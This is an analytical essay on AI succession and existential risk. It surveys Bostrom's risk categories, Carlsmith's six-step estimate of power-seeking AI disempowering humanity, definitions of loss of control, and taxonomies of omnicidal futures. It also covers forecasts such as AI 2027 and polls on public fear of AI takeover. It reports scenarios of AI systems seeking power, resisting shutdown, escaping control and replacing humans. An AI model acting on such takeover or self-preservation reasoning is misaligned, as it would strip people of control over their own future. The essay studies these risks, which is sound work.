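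One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about those people. The objection is sound when the question is whether successionism is true, since people can believe something for comfort and still be right. But Kulveit's account could be tested as social science. He expects the pressure to be greatest among those closest to the development of advanced AI. If he is right, successionism should be more common among developers than among equally well-informed people who don't build AI, and people should become more sympathetic to it after they join an AI company.

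### What would have to be true

Philosophers can settle some of this dispute without new facts. They can show that a trend in evolution gives nobody a duty to assist it, and that anyone who cares only about total wellbeing can object to replacement only for practical reasons. But they can't offer a proof that would make a committed utilitarian and a devoted parent agree on whether special ties matter in themselves.

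Both sides' conclusions then depend heavily on unsettled facts. Nobody knows whether AIs are or could be conscious. Shiller simply assumes that suitable machines would be, as do Shulman and Bostrom. Nobody has shown how to build a successor that would reliably turn out as its makers described. It is also unclear whether humans and AIs would have to compete for the same resources. A successionist who is wrong about any of these might give up the human future for nothing.

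Uncertainty of this kind seems to favour waiting, even for a strict utilitarian. Suppose a good successor civilisation would last a billion years. Delaying it by a century to study consciousness would sacrifice one ten-millionth of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a good outcome by more than about one in ten million. Bentham's Bulldog is less willing to wait, because he fears that measures to prevent a handover now would make one less likely ever to happen. If a century's pause had even a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss would be about 100,000 times greater than from the century's delay alone. Two utilitarians with identical values could therefore disagree about a moratorium on advanced AI because only one of them expected it to end.

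## Risk analysis: how it treats succession, and how it differs from fiction and advocacy

Risk analysts deal with disagreements about what will happen, rather than about what would be good. An analyst starts with a scenario, such as machines taking over the food supply, and looks for a causal path to it from the present. The analyst then lists the conditions that path requires, estimates its probability over a given time span, states how uncertain the estimate is, and names signs that would raise or lower it. A fiction writer can skip this, because a plot needs only one course of events that an audience will accept. In *The Terminator*, the military connects Skynet to everything and a war follows. An analyst would have to ask how often militaries do such things, and what happens when they don't.

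### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Much of the academic study of these dangers goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He compares risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how likely they are. He calls a risk existential if it could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and sorts such risks into four groups.

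| Category | What happens | Example | Does a successor exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | An engineered virus | Usually not |
| Crunch | Humans survive but never become posthuman | A world government that ends progress for good | No |
| Shriek | Posthumans arise, but in a narrow and undesirable form | One upload takes over | Yes |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what people value | Evolution erodes its values | Yes |

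The first shriek on Bostrom's list is takeover by an upload. He supposes that uploading arrives before human-level AI. Engineers could make an uploaded mind smarter by running it faster or giving it more hardware, and it could then work out how to improve itself further. If this happened suddenly, a single upload might become superhuman while everyone else stayed at roughly human level. It could then prevent others from uploading, and the future would reflect the preferences of one selfish person. Bostrom goes beyond a fictional plot by naming conditions that could fail. For example, the improvement might be gradual, or many people might upload at once.

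Bostrom lists flawed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek. In his example of a bang, a badly programmed machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. In Torres's terms, this extinction is terminal but not final, so it doesn't strictly count as a bang, and the shriek category fits better. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) avoids the difficulty by limiting its subject to catastrophes for humanity, a choice it calls pragmatic.

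Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no date. He offered only a rough ranking of the individual scenarios within each group.

He also looked for evidence that didn't require guessing the details of future technology. For example, astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, perhaps because nearly all of them destroy themselves. That would suggest a higher risk of human extinction, but it would be weak evidence about successors. A machine that had killed its makers could spread through space as they might have done, so the lack of any sign fits extinction with no successor better than it fits replacement.

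Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias", in which films and novels partly shape people's sense of what is realistic. Hardly any film shows humanity suddenly dying out with nothing to take its place. He advised readers to give more credence to dull scenarios and less to dramatic ones. This advice makes robot wars less credible, but it favours slow, undramatic successions like Butler's.

### Separating extinction from existential risk

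Crunches show how much Bostrom's definition depends on his values. Under it, humans who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, because they failed to become posthuman. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) suggests that most people would find it odd to class this future with extinction in a nuclear war. The paper traces the definition to three beliefs that few people hold together: transhumanism, strong longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing in them.

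Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They propose this partly because an analyst's values can affect which policies look safe, and the wrong policy may itself do great harm. Someone who counts permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe, for example, has a reason to oppose a permanent ban on advanced AI even if the ban would make human extinction less likely.

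Extinction is fairly easy to separate from values, since people who disagree about ethics can agree on whether anyone is alive. Dominance is harder, because an analyst has to decide how much loss of control counts as domination. Analysts can still treat the outcomes separately, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and ask for a separate argument for each. People live in scattered places and in very different circumstances, so a disaster that ended industrial civilisation might still leave survivors. Evidence that AI could cause such a disaster would therefore not show that it could kill everyone.

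*Endgame Philosophy*, a critique from the humanities, argues that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk needlessly high and so placed historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom did write that an "endurable" disaster could still be horrible, and he counted genocide as terminal for the people it destroys. But a ranking can affect where money and attention go in ways its author never recommended.

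### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) offered a much more explicit estimate. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over humans. He then estimates the probability of each of six claims, assuming the earlier ones are true.

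| Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
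| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for every figure. He puts the third claim no higher than 40 per cent partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems and the threat of lawsuits to deter companies. The fourth claim requires people to have responded badly to earlier, smaller accidents. He doesn't assume that the fifth would follow from the fourth, because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

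Carlsmith's 5 per cent is an estimate of the risk of dominance, so it is wrong to quote it as his probability of extinction.

The sixth claim also differs from the others in being largely a moral judgement. Carlsmith roughly follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts successors as part of "humanity" if they are moral agents. A successionist who accepted the first five probabilities might give the last claim only 10 per cent, which would reduce the overall probability to about 0.5 per cent.

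Multiplying six numbers makes the answer very sensitive to each of them. Setting every step to 0.9 gives 53 per cent, about ten times Carlsmith's figure. His own low and high values gave a range of about 1 to 40 per cent.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, in a short note that doesn't divide the new total among the six steps. Treating the first two steps as certain would by itself bring the total to nearly 10 per cent, so the new total doesn't show whether he had become more worried about controlling AI or just expected it sooner.

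### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

People who estimate the probability of a chain of events often don't adjust the later steps enough for the earlier ones having happened. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be a hard problem or an easy one. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20 per cent chance. Viewed separately, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26 per cent. If the first step happens, that is evidence that the problem is hard, so the forecaster should raise the estimates for the other two.

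Carlsmith knew of this danger and mentioned two others. Forecasters may be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. A catastrophe might also happen even if one of his claims was false, for instance if researchers built such systems out of curiosity despite weak incentives. He therefore regarded his figure as a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two for cases that didn't fit his claims. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, and then in terms of avoiding disaster. He got about 5 per cent each time, though by then he was used to thinking in the original six steps.

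In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith should ask how people might reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of asking how they might avoid one. Lifland compares this with a complaint by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to treat disaster as something that can happen in many ways.

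The same arithmetic can support either side. If lasting safety requires six things to go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the risk of failure is 47 per cent. Carlsmith's method makes disaster look unlikely by requiring a long chain of events for it, and the reverse method does the same to safety. An analyst has to study AI, companies and governments to decide which outcome needs the longer chain.

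### Numbers without a track record

Carlsmith acknowledged that he had no large set of past cases to draw on, unlike an insurer estimating the chance of a house fire. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and which considerations were uppermost in his mind. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and that highly specific visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong.

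These admissions are good reasons not to treat 5 per cent as a measurement. The exercise still has value, because Carlsmith offered the numbers mainly to help people disagree productively. If one critic rejects his third step and another his fifth, the first needs evidence about how AI systems behave in training and testing, and the second needs evidence about how governments respond to accidents. Readers told only that the risk is "significant" couldn't tell whether the two critics disagree.

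*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's claims with others that researchers can examine more directly, such as the claims that AI systems will know they are AI systems and be able to tell training from real use, that they will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that they will seek power to achieve those goals. Researchers can look for early forms of all three traits long before 2070, and what they find can change the final percentage, though it can't confirm it.

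### What it means to lose control

Much recent work uses the phrase "loss of control", but writers define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis of the scientific evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, applies the phrase to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes cases where people passively give control away.

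Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin instead with what people want to do. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Being in control in this sense has four requirements:

- People must be able to choose their goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
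- The parts of the system they rely on must pursue compatible goals.

Control can fail at any of these points, and the failure can be partial. For example, a town may lose control of its traffic but not its budget.

On this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a faulty program wrecked the records of every food warehouse in a country, people could no longer feed themselves reliably, but the program would not rule anyone. Conversely, an AI might copy itself onto so many computers that nobody could delete it, and then do nothing of consequence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would call this a loss of control, although people might go on doing everything they cared about. Neither case amounts to dominance by a successor. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for people to lose control in their sense has existed for a long time. Because the definitions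 differ, two experts who estimate the chance of "loss of control" may be estimating quite different things.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that experts disagree widely about the likelihood because they have different expectations about what future AIs will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. These three topics roughly match Carlsmith's first, third and fourth steps. The Singapore document recommends watching for "precursor" abilities, such as replicating without help or resisting shutdown, the kind of early sign that Bostrom's classification lacked.

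Researchers have also begun to grade the evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined studies of relevant abilities and asked whether each test measured what it claimed to, covered enough of the ability in question, and gave results that would hold outside the test. It found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, but attributed this to immature evaluation methods and warned against concluding that the risk is low. That caution is fair, because poor tests give too little information to support either a low or a high estimate of the risk.

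### Three doctrines and five ways to kill everyone

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort experts' views by the outcome they expect. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think that the first state or company to build a superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else, so humans would still rule. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" think that its builders will lose control of it, and that humanity will die out or be permanently subjugated. Despite its name, the "replacement doctrine" is about jobs, not the replacement of humanity. Its believers expect AI to take over many human tasks without ending or fundamentally reshaping civilisation.

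The scheme is useful because it shows what each camp would have to learn to change its mind. The first two camps both expect superintelligence fairly soon but disagree about whether its owners could control it. The third doubts that AI will transform the world that quickly or completely. Some of its members still expect machines to do nearly all work, with humans participating only as owners and consumers. Kulveit and colleagues described much the same economy, but saw it as a route to gradual disempowerment. The two groups therefore disagree less about jobs than about whether ownership would keep people in charge.

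Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify events involving AI that kill all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. In their story about states, governments program fleets of drones with "red lines", and one automatic response sets off another. Leaders struggle to reverse the escalation without looking weak. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen, planning to bargain with its private vaccine.

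The five categories cover every possible case because an intention to kill is either present or absent and, if present, has to belong to somebody. For that reason, we can't use the list to judge which case is likely. It does correct the common assumption that an AI catastrophe needs a hostile machine, since an AI intends the killing in only one of the five. By design, the taxonomy excludes extinction through falling birth rates, so it doesn't cover the peaceful replacement that Shiller recommended.

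### The sceptics' case

Many critics think such scenarios are too speculative to guide policy. Every version depends on abilities that nobody has fully demonstrated yet, and a weak step is easy to miss in a long argument. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, accept much of this. They say evidence for one step doesn't support the whole path, and they decline to give a probability of extinction.

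Other critics object to the effect of the warnings. When a 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Torres questioned the motives behind the warnings in Salon that year, writing that at least 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's funding came from the TESCREAL movements, many of whose members believe that a superintelligence will either kill everyone or create a utopia. On this view, people who seem to be warning against the technology are also promoting it.

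A warning's source of funding is a reason to check the warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong. A speculative risk isn't necessarily impossible, and it can be worth investigating. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this could not have happened, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time because the people deciding had to act on what they knew.

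Critics who call extinction risk a distraction would be right to complain if it drew journalists and officials away from present harms, even if the extinction scenarios were sound. But some measures address both problems. A law that required a named official to be able to overrule an automated decision would help a person wrongly refused benefits today, and would also make a gradual loss of human control less likely. Other measures do compete. Money spent on studying superintelligence can't also pay for inspectors to check hiring software, and a government that seized sweeping powers to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe could do real damage. Critics and analysts could make more progress by arguing over particular budgets and laws than by arguing over whether the subject is a distraction.

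### One scenario, written three ways

The difference between fiction, advocacy and analysis is easiest to see when all three have the same subject. Suppose people hand decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. A short story might go like this:

> Ruth Pell had chaired the water board for nine years before she tried to open a sluice gate herself. The river was rising, and the system that ran the gates had chosen to flood the allotments and spare the hospital. She thought it could spare both. The last engineer who had worked the gates by hand had retired to Spain, and the manual described pumps that no longer existed. The system answered all her questions politely and at length. By the time she understood the first answer, the allotments were under water. The hospital stayed dry, and in the spring the board voted five to one to stop holding meetings.

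An advocate could present the same outcome as an ideal:

Risk analysis treats succession as a possible outcome and examines how likely it is, how it could happen and what might prevent it. "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (Carlsmith, 2022) divides the path to human disempowerment into six premises and estimates a probability for each. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without an AI revolt, as AI replaces their labour and their role in institutions. Fiction such as Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* dramatizes one imagined course of events and doesn't need to show that it is likely. Advocacy argues for a particular outcome. An advocate might propose giving AI permanent control over public decisions once it has proved reliable, on the grounds that it never tires or takes bribes. A risk analyst would examine how that control could fail and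 whether people could still correct a mistake after the transfer.

An analyst treats it as a hazard and has to be much more exact. The outcome might be that by 2060 AIs make most of the decisions on which the world's people depend for food, water, power and defence, and that humans can't take those decisions back. Four conditions would have to hold:

1. Governments and companies let AIs decide, and not just advise, across most of these services.
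2. People lose the skills and equipment they would need to run the services themselves.
3. No court, rival system or older technology offers a workable way back.
4. Later attempts to regain control also fail.

The third condition reflects Sienicki and Sienicki's point that delegation alone doesn't disempower anyone. For example, a board that can replace its AI is still in charge.

As an invented example, suppose the conditions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, each assuming the ones before it. Multiplying them gives a risk of 2.7 per cent. A less worried analyst might choose 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and get less than 0.1 per cent, while a more worried one might choose 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 and get 26 per cent. All three analysts could watch the same signs. Their estimates should fall if water companies regularly practise working without their AI, and rise if changing suppliers takes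 those companies longer each year. The number of AI decisions that officials overturn would be harder to interpret, since a low number could mean that the decisions are good or that nobody checks them.

Describing loss of control as a hazard gives little sense of what it would be like, which the account of Ruth Pell's evening conveys in a few lines. It also leaves open whether the transfer of control would be wrong. Carlsmith denies that humans have "some deep right to power" over the AIs they build and thinks sharing power with them may eventually be the right path, but he objects to having it forced on people. The advocate's ideal and the analyst's hazard can therefore lead to the same outcome, and the difference is whether people knowingly chose it.

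### Telling the three apart

Comparing the three versions suggests some questions to ask of any text about a successor.

| Question | Fiction | Advocacy | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could show that it is wrong? | Nothing, since the events needn't happen | A better argument about what is good | Events, or evidence against a step |
| What does an extra detail do? | Makes the story more vivid | Makes the goal more appealing or more alarming | Makes the scenario less probable |
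| How does the author treat other outcomes? | Leaves them out | Argues against them | Gives them the rest of the probability |
| What is the reader meant to do? | Imagine it | Want it or oppose it | Expect it to a stated degree |

People most often get the question about detail wrong. "The water board loses control during a flood" can't be more probable than "the water board loses control", because every case of the first is also a case of the second. But the flood makes the event easier to picture, and people tend to mistake that ease for likelihood. An analyst who adds a detail should lower the probability, even if the detail makes the account more convincing.

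These questions work better on single claims than on whole works, since many authors mix risk analysis, fiction and advocacy. Critch and Tsimerman's classification, for example, is analysis, though it gives no probabilities. Their stated aim of building public support for preventive measures is advocacy, and they illustrate each category with fiction. In the story of unintentional extinction, robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030, outnumber human voters, and cover farmland with solar panels until most of the remaining people starve. Critch and Tsimerman offer these events as possibilities, so doubting the date doesn't refute their analysis, and a reader who finishes the story thinking that such a future is likely got that idea from the storytelling.

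### A borderline case: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's estimate. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AIs increasingly take over designing better AIs. Critch and Tsimerman describe it as an attempt at detailed prediction, with a decision point near the end of 2027 after which humanity may or may not die out. In one ending, the company keeps racing and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the other, it slows down and humans keep control of the AIs, though a small group holds most of the power.

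Much of *AI 2027* reads as fiction. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material to make it engaging, and the plot depends on a single decision by a small committee, as it might in a thriller. But *AI 2027* also comes with separate forecasts of computing power, the speed of AI research and the goals AIs might develop, with estimates that others could criticise. It presents the scenario as a prediction and says the happier ending is not a recommendation. A large part of it is therefore risk analysis, judged by whether anything could show it to be wrong.

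A drawback of the narrative form is that the whole story is unlikely to come true. If it contained only twenty independent events, each 90 per cent likely, the chance of all twenty happening would be about 12 per cent. The title can also mislead readers about the forecast. The authors have explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for the decisive advances when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought those advances were more likely to come after 2027 than by the end of it.

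A fair test of the forecast would examine the claims its argument depends on and ignore OpenBrain and its committee. Those claims are that AIs will soon do most AI research, that this will greatly speed up progress, and that developers won't be able to tell whether the resulting systems share their aims. Each could be true or false independently of the others. If AIs took over the research but progress hardly sped up, the forecast would have failed on the second claim, even if every date before that had been right.

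## Surveys, experiments and content studies: what people believe about successors

Public opinion affects which laws pass and which research gets money, but it is poor evidence about how likely a successor is or whether *AI 2027* was right. After a September 2026 poll in which most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, TPM's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warned against assuming that the majority view was "a good proxy for reality". The same warning applies, to a lesser degree, to the views of AI researchers.

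### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at the University of Cambridge, categorized the contents of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), concentrating on the English-speaking West in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. They found four recurring hopes about AI and paired each with a fear.

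| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity along the way |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody is needed |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over other people | Uprising: AI turns on its owners |

In Cave and Dihal's account, control separates each hope from its fear. People who control the machines that work for them enjoy a life of ease, but if they lose that control they may become superfluous, as Butler predicted. Of the four fears, only alienation does not require a successor. Uprising is the plot of the best-known films, obsolescence could leave machines in charge without a fight, and critics of uploading expect it to lead to inhumanity.

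Cave and Dihal devised the categories, and another team might have divided the same stories differently. A catalogue of stories also doesn't show how many readers take them seriously. For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan therefore asked a representative sample of 1,078 British adults about all eight ideas. Only ease and longer life aroused more excitement than concern. The other two hopes aroused more concern, so writers and the public evidently disagree about what counts as a hope. A quarter of the sample thought that AI meant robots, which suggests that some were reacting to an image from films.

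### Protector or successor?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) catalogued arguments instead of stories. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technology executives. Two language models separately broke down each guest's statements about AI's risks into premises and conclusions, and a third model compared the results and produced the final version. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196.

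Guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises where their reasoning diverged. About 40 per cent of these basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent concerned forecasts and only 11 per cent concerned values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to fix its faults, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could wipe out humanity.

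The researchers then grouped the arguments under broad questions, one of which was "Is advanced AI humanity's protector — or its successor?" They placed 20 chains of reasoning on the optimistic side and 16 on the pessimistic side. The most common optimistic argument was that AI would help people deal with dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic argument was that machines would make humans obsolete and take over the dominant role on Earth.

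However, several of the "optimists" did not expect humans to last. Four guests argued that machines can hibernate and repair themselves, so they could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died. The pessimistic list includes almost the same forecast, that machines will outlast fragile humans and inherit the distant future. These guests differ mainly over whether to welcome it. Values may matter more in arguments about succession than in those about existential risk in general, although a handful of podcast guests is too few to be sure.

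The guests rarely used the standard film plot. Four chains of reasoning followed the pattern of *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator*, with hostile machines rebelling against their makers, while 14 involved a superintelligence whose goals left no room for people. Fridman chose the guests, and the counts measure how often they offered each argument on one show, so neither number estimates how many experts hold the view.

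### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to find out what people think is bad about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned it into a real one. In a preliminary study, they asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They then gave British and American participants three outcomes to rank:

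- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people ranked no catastrophe as best, the death of 80 per cent of people as worse, and the death of everyone as worst. The researchers asked those who did whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who counts deaths should choose the first difference, since it involves four times as many. Someone who cares most about humanity's future should choose the second, because survivors could rebuild after the smaller catastrophe, but extinction would leave no survivors. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

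Parfit thought human extinction would be uniquely bad, but correctly expected most people to disagree. Only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans found it uniquely bad. Other participants, randomly assigned to altered versions of the question, gave very different answers.

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
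|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Participants read a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

In the reminder, Schubert and colleagues asked people to consider the long-term consequences of each outcome. They explained that humanity could recover from losing most of its members and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. In both countries, the reminder roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually neglect the long-term future when they answer, rather than simply judging it unimportant.

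The researchers attribute the other changes to sympathy for the victims. Most people feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, so they think more about the species. Sterility should have a similar effect because it kills nobody. It did in Britain, but the increase among Americans was too small to rule out chance.

The reminder was not neutral, because it mentioned the consideration that distinguishes the two answers, and some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers had in mind. The researchers also excluded anyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order, which removed slightly more British participants with the reminder than without it. This difference does not explain the result, because the British share still rises from 19 to 39 per cent when everyone who saw each version is counted.

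Among 65 Oxford students, 37 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting, as did 24 of 28 people (86 per cent) who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. This difference helps to explain why campaigners and the public often misunderstand each other. When campaigners warn of extinction, they are thinking of all the generations that would never live, while most of their listeners are thinking of the people who would die.

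None of the versions included a successor, so in Torres's terms participants were judging a final extinction. In the version with the wonderful future, they read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, both of which an AI civilisation might preserve. Adding a version in which everyone died but conscious machines carried on would help show whether people mind losing the future in general or specifically the human future.

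Coleman, Caviola and colleagues suspected that people want humanity to continue for its own sake, not only because future people would be happy. In the first study reported in their conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, people preferred a small population that lasted a very long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner. This supports their suspicion and suggests that many people would reject Shiller's case for happier artificial heirs even if they accepted his premises about happiness.

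### What arguments and stories change

People can think extinction uniquely bad without making its prevention their top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should spend far more on preventing extinction, but as one of several important aims. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent. People said the chance would have to be about 30 per cent for prevention to become the highest priority.

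The researchers also tried to change these priorities by giving people reasons, and mostly failed. This is compatible with the effect of Schubert and colleagues' reminder, because the two studies measured different things. A few sentences can draw attention to a neglected consequence of one imaginary disaster, but persuading someone to rank that disaster above healthcare or education is much harder, because the person already has views about those too.

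Argument does little to change experts' minds either. Koçak and colleagues report that in an earlier project, small groups of people with opposing views on AI risk spent months in structured discussion and hardly converged.

Stories might persuade people who are not persuaded by arguments. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press in October 2026 that there was a film called *Terminator* "where the robots came back and killed everybody" and that people relate to it. His remark shows that films give people a way to describe the danger, but he might have been just as worried without them.

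Research on robots gives little support to the idea that frightening films simply make viewers afraid. *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), by Shyam Sundar and colleagues, surveyed 379 older adults and found that those who remembered more robots from films and other media were less anxious about robots. This may be because people who like robots watch more films about them. *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (2015), by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, avoided that problem by using an experiment, in which people who read a science fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot found it less eerie than people who had not read the story. But the experiment had only 75 participants, and finding a robot eerie is very different from expecting machines to replace humanity.

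A direct test would measure beliefs about takeover before a film and again some months later, compare viewers with people who had watched something else, and allow for what viewers already believed. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that how people imagine the end of the world predicts how they respond to threats such as climate change and AI, including whether they want to prevent them. The same film could therefore alarm one viewer and leave another resigned. ORI's *The End of the World*, the outline of a research project that began in 2025, describes the scientific literature on public views of extinction as "scanty" and includes plans for experiments on how to communicate the risk.

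### American opinion in 2026

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about the danger of AI in the autumn of 2026, when AI executives were calling for a slower pace and the news often reported on AI agents that had escaped their makers' control. The consultancy Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Among people on the right, 61 per cent gave one of these three answers, compared with 72 per cent on the left.

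Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Much of the concern about extinction may therefore be about human misuse of AI rather than a successor. A person who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, for example, can say that AI threatens human survival without expecting machines to take over.

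Fewer questions deal with machines ruling people. In October, about eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These answers show that most adults want human control of AI, but don't show whether they think it is likely to fail.

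Surveys have found that most Americans oppose superintelligence. In 2023, 63 per cent of American adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, according to Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Just before the midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. One question was about a law and the other about companies, and voters differ from adults as a whole, so these figures don't show that opposition has weakened.

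Anthis and colleagues also asked about two other kinds of successor that most pollsters ignore. Between 66 and 71 per cent of respondents wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans, and between 68 and 72 per cent wanted to ban robot-human hybrids. In 2023, then, the public was at least as opposed to changing people as to building machines that surpassed them. Most Americans evidently didn't want people to merge with machines, which transhumanists often present as the safer option.

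### How much has opinion changed?

The best evidence of change comes from polls that repeat a question. The polling company YouGov asked Americans in 2023 and again more recently whether they were concerned about AI ending humanity. The share who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The two groups were about equally worried in 2023, and a partisan gap opened later. A general reaction to better AI should have affected both groups, so politics probably explains part of the change.

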